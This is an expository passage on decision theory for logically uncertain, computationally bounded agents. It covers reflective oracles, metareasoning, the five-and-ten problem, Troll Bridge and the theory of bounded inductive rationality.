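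Logical inductors avoid paradox by having limited knowledge of themselves. Other research examines whether agents with unlimited computing power can have accurate beliefs about one another. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a well-known model of an ideal agent, can't have accurate beliefs about another AIXI. It considers only environments that a program could generate, and no program can carry out AIXI's calculations, so none of those environments contains another AIXI.

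Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Players who learn by Bayes' theorem should give some positive probability to what the other players really do, but the others are learning about them in turn. An ordinary oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can, doesn't help. Even if it answers questions about all programs, it can't answer questions about the agents that consult it, because they are more powerful than programs.

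Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano found a way round this in 2015 with reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a machine M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer "yes" if it does, and "no" if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. In other cases, the oracle may answer at random.

A machine can ask an oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the oracle says. If the oracle says "yes" with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, the machine would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to say "yes" every time, making q equal to 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to say "no" every time, making q equal to 0. Only q = 1/2 is consistent. The machine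 with the two buttons, which could defeat any predictor that showed it a definite answer, therefore can't defeat one that answers by tossing a fair coin.

Players in a game can use such an oracle to reason about one another as ordinary parts of the environment. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who could predict each other perfectly would face a paradox, because each would want to beat the other's predicted move. With a reflective oracle, their beliefs can settle on a probability of one third for each move. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same.

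A program can't compute a reflective oracle, but it can print guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Taylor used such an oracle to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses for any reasonable set of beliefs over the class. They also considered players who don't know the rules of the game and learn by Thompson sampling, in which a player repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts on it for a while. In any computable game, such players come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

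Also in 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues extended AIXI to agents that predict their own future actions along with their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choices as evidence about other agents that run similar algorithms, which lets it cooperate in ways that agents that regard themselves as separate from the world cannot.

All these agents have far more computing power than any real agent. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, models based on reflective oracles bring back logical omniscience, the assumption that agents know every consequence of their beliefs. The limit-computable version doesn't solve this problem, because nobody can tell in general when its guesses are close enough to rely on.

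## How should an agent decide before it has worked out the consequences?

A calculation can be worth paying for, as the earlier bet on a digit of pi showed. Suppose an agent can take 5 for sure, or a bet that pays 8 if a distant digit of pi is even and nothing if it is odd. Without calculating, it should take the 5, because the bet's expected payoff is only 4. If it calculated the digit first, it could choose the better option and expect 6.5, so calculating is worth up to 1.5.

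The standard theory cannot account for this gain because it assumes logical omniscience. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, Savage (1967) described a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. Under his theory, she should compute the digit even if that cost more than the prize. Hacking's reply opens with a passage in which Savage asks whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

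### Deciding how long to think

In 1971 I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality from "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to deliberation. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian explain why type II rationality is needed, using the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

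Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed Good's idea into a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus what the agent loses by the delay. The agent keeps running the most valuable computation, and acts once none has a positive value. A computation that couldn't change the agent's choice brings no improvement. In the opening example, the result changes the choice half the time and then gains 3, so the expected improvement is 1.5.

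A common shortcut is to value each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards, but this can make the agent miss useful calculations. Suppose the bet pays 8 if two distant digits are both even or both odd. Calculating both digits is worth 1.5, but calculating only one leaves the chance of winning at one half. That first step is therefore worth nothing by itself, so an agent using the shortcut never starts calculating.

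Estimating the value of a computation also takes time, so the agent may have to decide how long to spend on the estimate, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how to divide a limited budget between planning the work and doing it. The regress is harmless in simple cases where planning the work takes a small, fixed amount of time. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* shows that, for a broad class of planning problems, ideal metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than solving the planning problem itself. But ideal metareasoning is still too slow to be practical, since it is meant to save time.

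According to *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, philosophers usually respond to the regress by either demanding less of rational agents or judging an act by the quality of the deliberation that led to it.

Russell and Subramanian respond by looking for the best program rather than the best act or the best deliberation. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better in the environments it is meant for. Russell points out in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) that such a program always exists, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs and at least one of them must do best.

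Finding that program can be hard. Even one kilobyte of program memory allows 2<sup>8192</sup> possible programs. Russell and Subramanian found optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail sorter as their example. In general, though, the designer has to work out how specified programs will behave, so bounded optimality moves the logical uncertainty from the agent to the designer.

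### Games in which thinking has a price

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) extend game theory to account for the computation players do. Normally a player picks a strategy, and working out which move it recommends doesn't affect the payoffs. In their "Bayesian machine games", a player picks a Turing machine instead, and the payoffs can depend on how much computation each machine does. That amount can depend on facts the player doesn't know, so the player may be unsure how long an answer will take.

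If the position of the digit varies from game to game, the opening example becomes a choice among three machines. One always takes the 5. Another always bets and averages 4. The third calculates the digit before choosing, and averages 6.5 minus the cost of the calculation.

A small penalty for choosing at random can leave a game with no equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Suppose that doing so lowers a player's payoff slightly compared with always playing the same move. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well as any random mixture before the penalty, and better after it, so neither player will randomise. But two fixed moves can't be an equilibrium either, because at least one player would want to switch.

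Limits on the players can also help them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they have unlimited computing power and play a known number of rounds, defecting throughout is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem, stated by Abraham Neyman in 1985, that players with limited memory also have an equilibrium in which they nearly always cooperate.

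This approach still counts only the computation players use to run a machine, not the computation they use to choose one, even though choosing requires knowing how well each machine would do on average. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the related objection that Halpern and Pass continue to describe the results of unfinished computations with ordinary probabilities. Russell and Wefald had argued that estimates made in limited time can't obey the probability axioms, since checking that they do would also take computation.

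### The five-and-ten problem

Savage was right to worry about paradox. To compare two acts, an agent must consider what would follow from each. If it is deterministic and knows its own program, it may be able to prove that it won't perform one of them. "If I took that act, I would get 10" is then a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways to evaluate such conditionals, one using graphs of what depends on what and the other using proof search.

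Demski and Garrabrant show how a search for proofs can fail even in a trivial decision. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. The program U, which stands for the rest of the world, returns 10 if the agent's program A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5. A works as follows:

- Search for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5, U returns x, and if A returns 10, U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
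- If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
- Otherwise, return 10.

If the search runs long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though $10 is better and the agent takes it by default. Let S be the sentence "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0".

1. Suppose that S is provable and that the search is long enough to find a proof.
2. The agent then has a proof that 5 is better, so A returns 5.
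3. U also returns 5, which makes the first half of S true.
4. A doesn't return 10, so the second half is true too. In classical logic, a conditional with a false "if" clause is true whatever follows "then".
5. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's theory can prove this, because the argument uses only the code of A and U.
6. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves S.

The agent eventually finds a valid proof of S and takes the $5. It rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it would yield nothing, and it can prove this only because it is going to reject the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, because rejecting the $10 makes S true.

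The problem doesn't depend on the bias towards 5 in the agent's program. Suppose the agent looks for the shortest proofs about what each act leads to and takes whichever act looks better. It takes the $10 here, since the genuine proofs are very short. But if we replace U with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the genuine proofs get longer while the spurious ones get hardly any longer, so at some point the agent finds a spurious proof first.

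### Conditioning on an act that won't happen

Probabilities alone don't solve the problem. The usual way to evaluate an act is to calculate the probability of each outcome given the act, which means dividing by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any outcome given that it does is 0/0, which is undefined.

A logical inductor approaches certainty gradually, so it can often do the division, but no theorem guarantees a sensible answer. Suppose an agent keeps taking the $5, and the price of "A returns 10" has fallen to 0.001. If the price of "A returns 10 and U returns 10" is 0.0009, the agent is 90% sure that taking the $10 would get it $10, but if that price is 0.0001, it is only 10% sure. Both sentences are refutable, so their prices must tend to 0 as the agent repeats such choices, but their ratio can be almost anything.

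Traders don't have to correct a bad ratio, because a logical inductor only has to prevent unlimited profits. If a trader can gain at most 1/n² dollars from the mistake on day n, its total gains are less than $1.65. The agent can therefore keep expecting little from the $10 note and never take it, so it gets no evidence that it is wrong.

One suggestion is that a real agent always has some doubt about what it will do, if only because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this doubt makes the division possible but doesn't make the answer reasonable. An agent that always takes the left path might go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would expect going right to be a disaster, because it would be malfunctioning at the time, and might go left for this reason alone.

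Another remedy is to make the agent try each act occasionally at unpredictable moments. This gives it real evidence, but only about what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its code. A theft caused by a rare random choice might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it. But the interviewer would reject an agent with a policy of stealing, and the agent would never learn this from random trials.

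### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule is a more direct defence against spurious proofs. If an agent proves that it won't take an act, it immediately takes that act. A consistent agent can therefore never prove that it won't take an act, so it can't dismiss an act on the ground that it won't happen.

Demski's post *Troll Bridge* gives an example from Sam Eisenstat in which this defence fails. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and not crossing 0.

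In the version with probabilities, the agent crosses if its probability of crossing is exactly 0, which is the chicken rule, and stays if its probability of staying is 0. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility, and stays if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent is certain of everything it can prove, and it can reason as follows:

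1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10.
2. I am then certain of this, so the expected utility of crossing is −10, which is worse than the 0 for staying.
3. If I cross anyway, it can only be because of the chicken rule.
4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing leads to −10.

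The agent stays where it is, although moving would have been safe. It isn't doing this because it has weighed a risk. Some caution would be reasonable, since it can't be certain that its own logic is consistent, but Demski points out that the agent would still refuse to move if being blown up were worth only −0.000001.

Random trials don't help the agent if the troll also blows up the bridge during them. According to Demski, an agent that uses logical induction may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, then discover the argument and stop. The argument doesn't affect an agent that learns only from experience, without proofs. Such an agent might never learn to cross if every trial ends badly, but it will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic.

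Eisenstat's example first appeared without the troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Garrabrant had suggested that an act's real consequences might be those with much shorter proofs than their opposites. In the example, the theory proves that the act leads to the bad payoff and never proves that it doesn't, so the suggestion wrongly counts the bad payoff as a real consequence of the act.

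A commenter on Demski's post thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent could cross only after proving that crossing is wise, and such a proof would show that its logic is broken, the commenter thought it had better not cross. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane. A player who assumes that only a lunatic would play the move, and that a lunatic would go on to lose, might reject a winning move. Demski's reply seems stronger, because the agent's only reason for thinking crossing is bad is its own refusal to cross.

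In 2021, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposed treating judgements about untaken acts as subjective, like probabilities, and constrained only by a few consistency rules. An agent could then see a proof that crossing leads to −10 and still expect crossing to go well, so the proof wouldn't stop it from crossing and step 3 would fail. However, the agent has to disregard something it has proved. The proposal also permits good judgements about untaken acts without explaining how an agent would arrive at them.

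### Testing promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid defining the rewards an agent would have received from options it didn't choose. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each one, it chooses an option, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent has a list of hypotheses, for example all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

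- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It rejects hypotheses only for good reason. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The five-and-ten problem is now easy, if the agent faces it repeatedly. Suppose the notes are worth 0.5 and 1, and the agent always takes the smaller one and estimates 0.5. One hypothesis recommends the larger note and promises 1. This is always more than the agent's estimate, so the agent has to test the hypothesis, and every test yields the promised 1. The agent therefore can't reject the hypothesis and must eventually raise its estimate to 1. Since the agent can't overestimate, it must then take the larger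 note in nearly every round. A proof that taking the larger note would yield nothing makes no difference, because the agent has to try it.

More generally, if a fast program can always find an option whose reward is at least some known amount, then in the long run the agent's average reward will be at least the average of those amounts.

A similar theorem covers options whose rewards look random. Suppose one option gives a reward equal to the binary digit of pi at position 2ᵗ in round t, and the other gives a known reward. One hypothesis always recommends the digit, with a promised reward of 0.49. If the digits are pseudorandom, the actual reward averages about 0.01 more than promised, so after 1,000 tests the total is about 10 more than promised. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, or any other that recommends the digit with a promised reward slightly below one half. The agent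 therefore learns to choose the digit when the known reward is below one half, and the known reward when it is above.

The theorem also applies to the choice at the start of this section. If we divide the payoffs by 10 and add an option to calculate the digit first, at a cost of 0.05, that option pays 0.6 on average. The agent must therefore come to earn at least 0.6 and can't settle for the sure 0.5. It learns from the results that calculating is worthwhile, without estimating the value of a computation in advance.

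### Building such an agent

Oesterheld and colleagues build an agent of this kind by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses that bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses money.

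Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that it can always eventually afford another test. In round n, hypothesis number i might receive 1/(n × i²). These payments are the only new money, so they limit how much the agent can overestimate in total. After a million rounds the limit is about 24, or an average of 0.000024 per round.

But learning can be extremely slow. With this allowance, the tenth hypothesis on the list needs about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> rounds to accumulate the 0.5 it needs to match a rival that reliably earns 0.5. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) reduces this to about 660 rounds but allows larger overestimates early on. Even then, a hypothesis in position 2<sup>100</sup> would need about 10<sup>119</sup> rounds.

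The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and no design can avoid this. If a hypothesis had as much computing time as the agent, it could work out the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for that option. The agent could never test this hypothesis, because it would always choose something other than what the hypothesis recommended.

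### Decisions that depend on the decider

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a choice between two options. One pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that always took the better option would face a contradiction, because whichever option it knew it would take, the other would pay more. Their agent instead learns to take the 0.5 nearly every time, because a hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a payoff of 0.5 is always correct.

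In theories of learning, an agent often has to minimise regret, the difference between what it got and what it would have got from the best option. Here regret is 0.5 in every round, whichever option the agent takes. An agent that can randomise unpredictably can avoid this, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require randomising.

Minimising regret is harmful in one version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. If the agent chooses the first option with probability p, that option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more.

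| Probability of the first option | Expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimised regret would never choose the first option and would get the lowest possible reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose it, because following a hypothesis that recommends it and predicts a reward of 0.75 does yield that reward. Philosophers disagree about the right choice in Newcomb's problem. On this theory, an agent judges an act by the rewards it has received when acting that way, so its choices usually agree with evidential decision theory.

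### Two such agents in a game

When two of these agents play each other, they can settle on nearly any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and its partner gets 0. Each agent can guarantee itself 0.25 by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each 0.75, so lasting cooperation is possible.

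To prove this, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a pair of agents that cooperate in most rounds and always estimate a reward of, say, 0.5. Occasionally, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more, while the other makes whichever move is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 gets only 0.25 in these tests, so the agent can keep rejecting it. Each agent cares only about its reward in the current round, so neither is building a reputation.

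This proves that cooperation is possible, but not that agents will usually reach it. The same construction can hold them to a pattern that yields barely more than 0.25. It can also make an accurate hypothesis fail every test, because the conditions don't require the tests to be representative. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and predicts a payoff of 0.7 would be right in most rounds, but the agent tests it only when the other player defects and the payoff is 0.

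### Limits of the theory

Like those of logical induction, the theory's guarantees apply only in the long run. An agent that will eventually treat digits of pi as fair coins may still bet on them foolishly for a long time. Oesterheld and colleagues say that people could not use any theory in practice to work out what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture.

The agent also ignores how a choice affects later decisions, so it wouldn't give anything up today for a calculation that becomes useful only tomorrow. And it has to keep trying hypotheses that predict a better result than it expects, even when following them is dangerous. That is acceptable when the loss from any mistake is at most 1 and another round always follows, but not when a single mistake could be irreversible.

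Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether stronger conditions could make the agent's beliefs coherent, as a logical inductor's are in the limit. They also leave open whether the theory could help build better practical systems. The agents in Demski's later work on trust maximise expected utility, so they still need expectations about acts they won't take.
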